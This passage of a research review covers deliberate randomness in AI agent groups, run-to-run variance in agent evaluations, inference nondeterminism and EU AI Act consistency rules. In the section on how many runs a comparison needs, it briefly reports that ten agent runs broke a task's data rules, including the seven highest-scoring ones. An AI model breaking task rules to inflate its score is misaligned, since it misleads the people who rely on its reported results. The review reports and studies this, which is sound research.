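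Chong and colleagues also calculated how much randomness the stronger agents would need. Their formula assumes a large population, but with the pilot's estimates, it shows that these agents would need to decide by coin flip about 86% of the time when they make up six elevenths of the group. That share approaches 100% as the stronger model's share of the group approaches 100%. An agent would therefore have to know how common its own model is, and a fixed level of randomness could become too low as the model becomes more common.

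### Random delays and central schedulers

Engineers already use deliberate randomness to spread requests over time. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a case without it, in which one model provider failed and 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup that could accept only 15 a minute. Every rejected request was retried after exactly two seconds, so the retries arrived together, and the repeated waves eventually crashed the software routing the requests. For this kind of failure, *FailureAtlas* (2026) recommends exponential backoff with jitter, which means waiting longer after each failure and adding a random amount to each wait. The randomness breaks up the waves, but the longer waits matter too, because a backup that accepts 15 requests a minute needs nearly seven minutes to accept 100, however well they are spread.

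A scheduler can do the same job without randomness. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) put one between a group of coding agents and the model service they shared. It limited how many requests could run at once and slowed the agents down when the service was under strain. Under heavy load, between 72% and 100% of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0% to 18% with the scheduler. A scheduler is usually the better choice for a company that runs all the agents, since the company can also record which agent got which slot. Random delays are more useful when the agents belong to different companies and nobody can schedule them all.

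### Testing the whole crowd

A test of one agent would miss most of these failures. Avoiding a road because others may rush there is sensible for one agent and causes trouble only when 50 copies do it on the same morning. The test therefore has to include about as many copies as will share the resource once deployed. It should also vary the messages they receive, since one added sentence lengthened the average trip by half an hour.

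Agreement among the agents isn't always a problem. In the server experiment, the Haiku agents all chose server A, which did no harm when only six jobs were waiting or when the agents had a second chance to submit. The test should therefore compare completed work or travel time with what the resource could have delivered, and report the results separately for agents and people.

Agents sharing a resource need to vary their choices, and deliberate randomness is only one way to achieve that. Giving agents different information worked when a quarter of them got the warning, and different habits may have been enough for the human groups. Buying agents from several companies might also help, but when Ezaki and colleagues gave Sol and two Gemini models the same identifiers in the participation task, the models made the same choice in over 90% of cases. Randomness has the advantage that it doesn't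 rely on differences between models, provided that each agent gets its own draw, acts on it, and uses odds that fit the capacity of the resource.

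## Group tasks in which randomness did not help

Random choices can help a group that is stuck or whose members are crowding together, but many groups have neither problem. Some need better information about where to look, and others need members who behave consistently long enough for the rest to adjust to them.

### Searching for a word

*Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* describes a test of randomness in a more open-ended task than colouring. 1,875 people in 125 groups of 15 searched 20,000 English nouns for a hidden target. The closer a noun was in meaning to the target, the more points it earned, so if the target was "dog", "cat" would score highly. In each of 25 rounds, players had seven seconds to enter a noun. They then saw its score, along with the latest nouns and scores of their neighbours in the network. Everyone's bonus depended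 on the best noun anyone in the group found.

Each group played five games, each with a new target. In one game the players worked alone, in another they shared their nouns without bots, and in the other three they had one of three types of bot. Two bots joined the network in each of these three games, one with seven human neighbours and one with four. In every round, each bot picked one of its neighbours' nouns and passed it to the other bot, which showed it to its own neighbours.

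The three types of bot differed only in how they picked the noun. Suppose a bot's neighbours had entered "cat", "dog", "rat" and "desk". The most-similar bot would relay "cat", which is closest in meaning to the other three on average. The least-similar bot would relay "desk", and the random bot would relay any of the four with equal probability.

For 100 of the groups, the researchers added a decoy, a second noun that raised the scores of the words around it. Some decoys were narrow, and the wide ones raised the scores of 12,000 nouns.

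People guessed closer to the target in groups than alone, but no type of bot reliably improved on a group without bots. The most-similar bot did better in the easier versions of the game. Its effect without a decoy was 0.56 standard deviations larger than with a low, wide decoy (95% interval 0.05 to 1.07). This is a difference between two versions of the game, so it doesn't show that groups with the bot outperformed groups without bots in either version. The pattern was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured the best noun in each game, which determined the bonus, instead of the average guess. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result when it calls group performance with this bot "superior" in easier versions.

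The random bot showed no benefit, even though the two bots added 11 links to the network, which could have helped on their own.

### Relaying at random and acting at random

Relaying a noun at random is much weaker than acting at random. The bot's noun always came from a person, so the bot could spread an idea across the network but never add one. If all its neighbours were guessing animals, it relayed an animal. By contrast, a colouring bot that turned purple at random could create an arrangement that no greedy player would have chosen.

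Entering random nouns would probably not have worked either, because there were too many to choose from. In the colouring game, a random pick had a one in three chance of freeing Ann. But once a group has found the 200th-best of 20,000 nouns, a random noun beats it only about once in 100 tries. Two bots guessing throughout a 25-round game would have only a 40% chance of finding a better noun, and people who understood the words would be improving in the meantime.

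The players also had a problem that random moves don't solve, because a random move can get a group out of a bad position but doesn't help it choose where to go next. Wide decoys made the game harder without trapping groups around the decoy. The researchers' explanation is that so many unrelated words had high scores that players could no longer tell which meanings were worth exploring.

Language models did get stuck in a similar game. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players took turns making ten guesses each, starting from a hint, which was the best guess passed on by earlier players. When all the players were Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, they stayed close to the hint in 99% of turns, however poor its score, and stopped improving after about five turns. People searched more widely when the hint was poor than when it was good.

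Games with both people and agents had an average best score of 87.8, compared with 65.3 for games with only agents. They also scored higher than games with only people. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score only to 72.8. The agents already sampled their words at a temperature of 0.7, and Li and colleagues report that the main results held at other temperatures.

More variety did not always raise scores. People who played all ten turns alone used the widest range of words but scored lower than people who took turns. Nothing seems to have prompted the agents to search more widely when the hint was bad. A designer could add a rule that does this, like the conflict trigger for colouring agents.

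### Agents that change their answers too often

In Group Binary Search, each player picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target between 51 and 100. The players can't talk to each other. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games also by how much. They have 15 rounds to find the target.

The table shows the share of games that groups solved when they learned the size of the error.

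| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 52% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Different models together | 14% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose ten players each pick 5 and the target is 70. They learn that their total of 50 is 20 too low. They win if each adds 2, but if each adds 20, the total becomes 250, which is 180 too high. The models tended to overreact in this way, while people mostly reacted too little.

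The models also changed their numbers after almost every round, and no model agent kept the same number for a whole game. Some people did, especially in larger groups, so the other players had fewer changing numbers to account for.

Nobody chose this volatility, and much of it was a predictable overreaction, so it is not deliberate randomness. Adjusting the randomness of the models' sampling didn't remove it. Results were broadly similar at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and also when each agent in a small group had a different temperature.

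Training had more effect. It raised the probability that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, would keep its number from almost 0 to almost 100%. Groups often did best with versions of the model between these extremes. Agents in Kestrel Institute's colouring simulations also did best when they acted in only some rounds. A random draw may therefore be more useful for deciding whether an agent moves than for deciding where it goes.

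In this game, however, agents that know the size of the error don't need to randomize. Each can divide the error by the number of players and adjust its own number by the result. Identical agents are well suited to this, because the rule works only if everyone follows it.

The models in these tests are now old, and even they did not always do worse than people. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step and learned only whether the total was too high or too low, it solved 100%, 100% and 45% of games across the three group sizes, compared with 86%, 48% and 35% for people given the same feedback. The volatility is a reason to test how a particular model behaves in a group, since it is not a fixed property of language models.

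Overactive agents can also disrupt people. In *Human-Agent Coordination in a Group Formation Game*, Takko, Monsivais and colleagues (2021) gave each of 30 players one of three colours and had them swap places on a network until players of the same colour were connected. The agents chose their swaps using probabilities fitted to how people had played an earlier version of the game.

In a study by Takko and colleagues, groups of 30 people earned full points in all four of their games. Groups of 15 people and 15 agents did worse over nine games, although they attempted about 88 swaps per game, compared with 61 in the all-human groups. The agents kept breaking up clusters that were already large enough to earn points. Their randomness could have caused this, but so could their goal, which was to build complete clusters of ten, while people started earning points at six. The study had only 30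 human participants, so its results are suggestive at best.

### Partners who learn each other's habits

People often coordinate by making themselves easy to predict. Woźniak and Knoblich studied this in *Communication and action predictability* (2022), using a cooperative version of rock-paper-scissors in which two partners scored only if they chose the same object. In every round, the computer independently blocked one object for each player, so partners couldn't agree on rock every time. They played 12 blocks of 18 rounds.

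Without any way to communicate, the best plan is for both partners to settle on the same order of preference, such as rock first and paper second. Each then plays rock in two thirds of rounds and paper in the remaining third. The chance that they match is

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

or ten rounds out of 18. If either partner chooses evenly at random, the chance is one third, or six rounds out of 18, whatever the other does. Being predictable therefore gains nothing until the partner has noticed the pattern and adopted it.

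The 20 pairs in this experiment averaged about seven matches per block. They made more predictable choices than when they competed against each other, but few pairs found a shared order. Some players kept choosing one object, then went back to varied choices when their partner didn't follow.

Suppose one partner has a noise level of 10%, with its random picks split evenly between its two open objects. Once the pair has a shared order, this noise lowers the expected number of matches slightly, from 10 to 9.6 per block. But the other partner sees only whether each round succeeded. The noise makes the benefit of a shared order harder to notice, so that partner may give up before detecting it. The gap between the results of a shared order and chance shrinks by a tenth, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as many rounds. At 30% noise, it takes about twice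 as many.

A second experiment let each player send one signal per round, with no agreed meaning. Nine of the 20 pairs worked out how to use it and averaged 10.3 matches per block, while the other 11 stayed at chance level. Players who sent more informative signals also tended to make more predictable choices, so signalling and predictability worked together.

In a third experiment, the partners could talk before choosing, and nearly all pairs had almost perfect scores. Typically, one player proposed an object and the other accepted it or said that it was blocked. The players' choices were also more varied than when they were competing. Unpredictable choices did no harm once each player could find out what the other was about to do.

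An agent whose partner is trying to learn its habits should therefore announce its random moves in advance. If it can't, it could mark them afterwards so that the partner can ignore them when working out the agent's usual rule. The disclosed games in the colouring experiment didn't test either approach, because they revealed the bots but not which moves were random.

Agents need to be predictable only when they cooperate. According to *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), studies of human-AI teams commonly report that AI teammates must be predictable, particularly when they have a lot of autonomy. In competitive rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a player's habits to win. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) suggests that playing against another person can therefore make people's choices more random, as each player detects and responds to the other's biases.

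### Bots that help by following a rule

Bots can also help a group by changing who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, groups of 16 people played a game in which they could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. A group earned most if everyone paid, but each player could save money by accepting gifts and giving nothing. Players could sometimes add or cut a link, knowing whether the other person had paid in the last round.

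In the first part of the experiment, each person had a link to one bot, which could offer that person extra chances to change links. The researchers ran eight groups under each of these conditions:

| What the bots offered | People paying in the first round | People paying in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| Links to add or cut, chosen at random | 67% | 68% |
| Links to non-payers, to cut | 60% | 79% |
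| Links to payers, to add | 70% | 32% |

With random offers, cooperation held steady instead of collapsing. But people could see how the other person had behaved and refuse an offer that didn't suit them. The bots also gave them many more chances to change links, which may have mattered more than the randomness. Offering only links to non-payers worked better than random offers and was the only approach that raised cooperation. Offering only links to payers worked far worse than random offers, because it helped non-payers attach themselves to people they could exploit.

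The researchers then tested a single bot with five links in each of eight more groups. The bot always paid, and it treated each neighbour as follows:

1. If the neighbour had not paid in the last round, the bot cut its own link and connected to someone who had.
2. If the neighbour had paid but was linked to a non-payer, the bot suggested cutting that link.
3. If the neighbour and all the neighbour's contacts had paid, the bot suggested a link to another payer.

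Cooperation was significantly higher than in the groups without bots (p < 0.001). By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's actions were suggestions to add a payer. This approach had failed when bots used it from the start, but it worked here because the bot first helped people get away from non-payers.

The bot still chose at random, for example among several non-payers, but only between options that its rule ranked equally. People could understand and predict what kind of suggestion they would get. In a separate test of the bots that suggested cutting links to non-payers, the benefit remained when people were told which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them. These experiments show that a designer who knows what is going wrong can sometimes target it directly. They don't compare the rule with noisy actions in the same game, so they can't show that rules are better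 in general.

*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) found that, in a herding task, people did about as well with agents that had learned by trial and error as with rule-based ones. It recommends rules where predictable behaviour matters, but notes that writing them often requires extensive study of how people play.

The number of bots also affects cooperation, even when the bots don't change anyone's payoff. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, analysed a similar dilemma mathematically, with simulated players who copied successful neighbours. They placed the bots at random and asked how many would best support cooperation. Some bots rewarded cooperation and punished its absence, while others were neutral.

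Suppose every player has *k* neighbours, and cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*. If the network alone can't sustain cooperation, the smallest share of rewarding bots that makes cooperators the majority in the long run is

*p*\* = (*kc*/*b* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

With four neighbours, a cost of 2 and a benefit of 7, that is about 5%. Neutral bots need a share of about 17%. They help by taking up places in the network, which reduces contact between cooperators and the players who exploit them. In simulations with these values, cooperation was highest when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. With more bots than that, cooperators had trouble forming clusters and spreading.

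These percentages come from a model in which payoffs have only a slight influence on whom players copy, so they are not a guide to staffing a real team. Fu and colleagues also leave the question of where best to place bots mostly to future work. But the result for neutral bots shows that when a group improves after noisy bots join, the improvement may come from the presence of bots in those positions rather than from their randomness. Researchers studying noise therefore need to compare noisy bots with bots in the same positions that don't act at random, as the colouring experiment did.

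### When randomness is likely to help

Taken together, the experiments suggest four conditions for using random moves to free a group:

1. **The group is stuck.** It is in a local minimum, unlike the word-search groups with wide decoys, which were confused about where to look.
2. **A wrong move is cheap and easy to reverse.** A bad colour lasts a second or two, while a bad move on the collapsing bridge can end the game.
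3. **Someone can recognise success.** Otherwise nobody knows when to stop the random moves. In the word search, the researchers multiplied the displayed scores by a different random number in each game, so players couldn't tell whether they had found the best noun.
4. **No label or message would do the job.** Partners who could talk scored almost perfectly in cooperative rock-paper-scissors, and numbering identical agents is usually easier than having them draw lots.

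No experiment has tested the four conditions together. The fourth has the strongest support, because several experiments compared groups with and without labels or messages. The support for the second and third comes more from simulations and from reasoning about what random moves do after a group has succeeded.

Crowded resources are a partial exception. Drivers who flip coins to choose between two equal roads don't need to know when to stop flipping, because the coin flips keep the traffic close to an even split. But they still need to be sure that a central scheduler couldn't assign the roads instead.

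The colouring game meets all four conditions, partly because its designers prevented the players from talking or seeing the whole network. The two university departments with clashing timetables meet the first three, at least while the timetable is still a draft, but fail the fourth because their offices can telephone each other.

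## Testing an agent that varies from run to run

When researchers test whether random moves help a group, the same agent may do well in one test and badly in the next. Because agents built on language models already vary this way without added noise, researchers who test them have worked out how many runs a fair comparison needs and how to measure consistency. Most of these methods assume that an agent should behave the same way each time, so they need some changes for an agent that is random on purpose.

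### Why one run says little

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents vary from run to run on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for which automated tests decide whether a repair works. They tested 12 combinations of three language models, two scaffolds (programs that give a model its task and carry out its commands) and two temperature settings. Each combination attempted every problem ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

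Most published scores come from a single pass through the problems. Across ten passes, the gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A gain of two or three points between versions, each tested with one pass, may therefore be due only to chance.

Even a score averaged over 500 problems can vary by a few points from run to run. Suppose an agent always solves 100 of the problems, never solves 250, and solves each of the other 150 half the time. Its score will average 35%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 1.2 points. The best and worst of ten such scores will usually be nearly four points apart. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

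Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the spread. At zero, the standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and each was at least as large as for the same model and scaffold at its usual temperature.

Tiny differences early in an attempt can determine whether it succeeds. In one example at temperature zero, two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

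### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many passes a tester needs to tell two agents apart. If both agents' scores have a standard deviation of *σ* and the true difference between them is *Δ*, each agent needs about

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*/*Δ*)²

passes. The 1.96 sets the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes.

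| Standard deviation of scores | Passes per agent to detect 2 points | Passes per agent to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest measured) | 2 | 8 |
| 1.5 points (median) | 9 | 36 |
| 1.8 points (highest measured) | 13 | 51 |

Each pass covers 500 problems, so nine passes average over 4,500 attempts per agent. A team that cares about a single task doesn't get this averaging. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Runs of a typical pairing differed from one another more than the six pairings' averages did. With only three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

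The best program from three runs was still reliably better than the program from a single run, as long as the researchers first discarded runs that broke the task's data rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

Repeating a test shows how an agent does on the tasks in that test, but not how it would do on others. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems at a low temperature. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed every time or failed every time. Even unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the uncertainty about a typical model's ability on new problems by only 14%.

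Repeating runs helps more when two models attempt the same questions, because a hard question is usually hard for both and its difficulty mostly cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging many runs reduces this to between two and four points.

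### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent with a 50% success rate might solve half its tasks every time, or solve every task half the time. Two measures tell these cases apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent attempts a task *m* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are

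pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The tester then averages each estimate over all the tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in six of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten. Every choice includes at least one success, because only four attempts failed, so the agent scores 100% on pass@5. Only six of the choices are all successes, so it scores 2.4% on pass^5.

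The first row below gives Bjarnason and colleagues' results for DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding. The other rows are calculations for two imaginary agents with the same success rate on a single try.

| | One try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Agent with the same 34.4% chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
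| Agent that always repeats its result | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

The real agent falls between the imaginary ones. It solves some tasks reliably and almost never solves others. On about 37% of tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures.

Pass@k matters when someone can check the results and throw away the failures, as a programmer with good automated tests can. If every attempt has consequences, as when an agent issues refunds, pass^k matters. The two scores can differ greatly. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

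The choice between pass@k and pass^k also applies to a group with noisy bots. Departments drafting a timetable can let the group try five times and keep the best draft, so a high pass@5 is enough. A delivery team that has to agree on routes every morning needs a high pass^k.

### When less randomness makes an agent worse

Random choices can help a single agent as well as a group. With the simpler of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. With the other scaffold, the figures were 34.4% and 19.2%. These are averages over ten passes with standard deviations of at most 1.5 points, so luck can't explain the gaps. But the effect depends on the model. Devstral-2 did about equally well at both of its settings (63.5% and 63.8% with the simpler scaffold), and Qwen3-32B averaged 16.4% at both settings with that scaffold.

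One possible reason is that some models get stuck in loops at low temperatures. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that reason at length before answering. At temperature zero, one small model repeated itself endlessly in 30% of its answers, while the larger model it had learned from did so in 4%.

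Their explanation resembles the stuck timetable. Suppose the examples in a model's training take a useful next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it will give each step a probability of 14% and restating the fact 30%. At temperature zero, the model restates the fact every time. At temperature 1.0, it tries one of the steps 70% of the time, and sooner or later picks the right one.

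Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap, because the model still gives the right step too little probability and takes longer than a better-trained model would. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also warns that a higher temperature often lowers accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues didn't test whether loops caused DeepSWE-preview's lower scores at temperature zero.

A tester who sets the temperature to zero to get steadier results may therefore be testing a worse agent than the one that will be deployed. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever a model allowed it, and they list this among their study's limitations. If an agent needs a higher temperature to do its best work, their figures could overstate how reliable it would be at that setting.

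### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, so the variation that remains has another source. Part of it is incidental nondeterminism in the computers that run the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the number of requests a server handles at once:

1. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
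2. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token. The chip divides this work among many small processors, or cores, and the way it divides a sum sets the order of the additions.
3. The fastest division depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. In a large batch, each core can take whole sums. In a small one, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts.
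4. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control.
5. The scores for the next token therefore differ slightly from one request to the next. If two tokens are nearly tied, a different one can come out on top, and the rest of the text follows from it.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation isn't caused by cores finishing in an unpredictable order, a common alternative explanation. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

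To show the effect, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Differences like these can affect test scores too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that changing the batch size and the number and type of chips could shift one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% at temperature zero. Their remedy is to reduce the rounding errors by computing with more digits.

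### What the cure fixes and what it costs

Batch-invariant computation fixes the order of additions, so a request gets the same answer however many others the server is handling. When Thinking Machines Lab switched it on, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the method slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version.

Later versions slow the model less, though the figures come from different models, machines and workloads. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The slowdown can be worse when requests share a server. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), the total output of a server handling 11 requests fell by 56% when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

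*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the repeatable modes built into two such programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. These modes are slow because they use one cautious method for each type of calculation. Detent keeps the fast methods but fixes the choice between them in advance, so the choice no longer depends on the batch. This took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of every batch the same and reports a slowdown of 5.4% to 6.9%.

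Accuracy scores can hide the problem that these methods solve. Xin and colleagues gave one model the same 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The model's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its overall accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point.

Batch-invariant computation lets a designer remove accidental randomness while keeping the deliberate kind. In Xin and colleagues' tests, 512 answers sampled at temperature 1.0 with fixed seeds came out exactly the same when the researchers reran them in different batches. This reproducibility also makes it possible to rerun a disputed decision with its recorded seed.

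However, this fix guarantees the same output only on the same setup, and *Batch Invariance*, the guide to the feature in vLLM, another widely used program, still describes the feature as a beta version. The fix is also mainly available to teams that run their own models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that customers of a hosted model can't hold it constant, because its version, its load and the machines behind it can change at any time.

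It also doesn't reliably make an agent better. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined it with temperature zero for three computer-use models. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's share by more, from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the variation between runs had come from vague tasks that the agent could reasonably interpret in more than one way.

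### Scoring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one for general assistants and one for airline customer service. They score consistency from 0 to 1. The score for outcomes compares the variance of an agent's results on a task with the largest variance possible. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed ¼, so the score is

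1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1 on a task, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

An agent that always fails also scores 1, as would a group of greedy agents that got stuck in every game, so the score should be reported with the success rate. Using only five runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If its true success rate on a task is one half, the expected score from five runs is 0.2 instead of 0, because five results can't split evenly and will often be lopsided by chance.

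Scores were low for all the models and improved little over two years of new releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

Two further scores compare the paths an agent takes through a task, which Rabanser and colleagues call trajectories. The first compares how often the agent uses each type of action. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are), averaged over all pairs of runs. The second compares the order of actions. It is 1 minus the average number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, with each count divided by the length of the longer sequence.

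Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and then runs a test. On the next run, it edits first, then reads, then tests. Both runs contain the same proportion of each action, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of three steps, so the order score is 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in real agents, which chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order.

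A deliberately random bot also gets different values on the two scores. For example, a colouring bot with 10% noise might be in a position where green is always the greedy choice. In a five-minute game it makes 200 decisions, typically about 187 greens and 13 other colours. Any two games will have nearly the same proportions, so the frequency score will be about 0.996. But the other colours will come at different moments, so the sequences will differ at about 25 of the 200 decisions, and the order score will be only about 0.87. In a longer game the frequency score would be even closer to 1, while the order score would stay about the same.

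In real games, the greedy choice changes as the neighbours change colour. The group may also reach the same solution with the colours swapped, so that the bot is mostly green in one game and mostly purple in the next. The tester should therefore record whether each choice came from the greedy rule or the random step, as well as the colour the bot picked.

Rabanser and colleagues let users leave the trajectory scores out of the overall consistency score when varied paths are useful, as in open-ended creative work. For a deliberately random agent, it makes sense to leave out the order score but keep the frequency score. If a bot's frequencies change from game to game, it isn't following a fixed policy, and its overseer should know that. But a high frequency score doesn't show that the noise is at the level the designer promised, because the score only compares runs with one another. A bot with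 30% noise in every game would also score above 0.99.

### Testing the whole group

None of these scores measures whether a bot's randomness helps the group, which is the reason for adding it. A bot that behaves inconsistently can still make the group's results more consistent. If groups of people solved a particular network in 67% of games, their outcome score would be 0.12. If noisy bots raised the share solved to 85%, the score would rise to 0.49.

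The test therefore has to measure group results, and it should count sessions instead of decisions or people. In a five-minute colouring game, three bots make about 600 decisions, but the group succeeds or fails only once. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for how much related observations overstate the evidence. If a session supplies *R* observations with a correlation of *ρ*, treating them as independent understates the variance of the average by a factor of

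1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*

The 17 people in a game all win or lose together, so *ρ* is 1, the factor is 17, and their 17 results count as one independent result. If the tester asked them how satisfied they were and their answers had a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 4.2, and the 17 answers would carry about as much information as four independent ones.

Running more sessions helps more than measuring the same ones more precisely. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study where models repeatedly revised the program around them. With 27 independent series of revisions, the smallest average gain the study could reliably detect was about 6.5 points. Re-testing the same 27 series without limit would have lowered that only to about 5.9 points, although this estimate assumes a particular amount of noise in each test.

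Each session needs a new random seed. A tester who fixes one seed to get repeatable results sees the same random choices every time, and learns only how the group does with that sequence, which may be a lucky or unlucky one. Sessions with people also need new players, because people remember what they learned in the last game.

The tester should give the same tasks to groups with noisy bots, groups with noiseless bots in the same positions, and groups without bots. In Shirado and Christakis's main experiment, some conditions may have had easier networks than others by chance. Using the same networks in every condition would remove much of this luck, as Wang's question-by-question comparisons do for language models.

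Even with these precautions, detecting small effects takes many sessions. The table assumes that groups without bots succeed in 67% of sessions, and uses the same threshold and 80% chance of detection as before. It doesn't account for the sessions saved by using the same networks. The last column assumes 17 people in each group with bots and 20 in each group without.

| Success rate with noisy bots | Sessions per condition | People needed |
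|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 85 | about 3,100 |
| 77% | about 310 | about 11,500 |
| 72% | about 1,330 | about 49,000 |

A designer whose agents work only with other agents can easily run thousands of simulated sessions. Tests with people can realistically detect only large changes in the success rate, and detecting rare misbehaviour takes far larger samples. If the task continues after the group has succeeded, the tester should keep the session running to measure how much the bots disrupt the solution.

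## Stating in advance what may be random

If a test shows that an agent departs from its greedy rule in 7% of its decisions, nobody can tell whether that is too often or too rarely unless the designer specified the intended rate beforehand. Existing rules on AI rarely require this. They call for consistency, repeatability or good records, and leave designers to work out whether an agent that acts at random can comply.

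### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest technical requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts. An agent that sorts job applications would usually count as high-risk, while a bot that shuffles a draft timetable probably would not.

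Under Article 15, providers must give high-risk systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must also "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the law. The words "in those respects" apply the demand for consistency to the system's accuracy and robustness, not to each output. An agent that chooses at random between two equally suitable options can therefore comply if its accuracy holds steady. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page, from the Act's explanatory preamble, also ties consistent performance to a system's intended purpose, and a designer can make varied behaviour part of that purpose.

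Another clause requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise inside the system. A lawyer could argue that a random move is an inconsistency. The word appears beside "errors" and "faults", which suggests that the legislators meant accidents, but the text is unclear. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the robustness rules in this article of the Act more generally.

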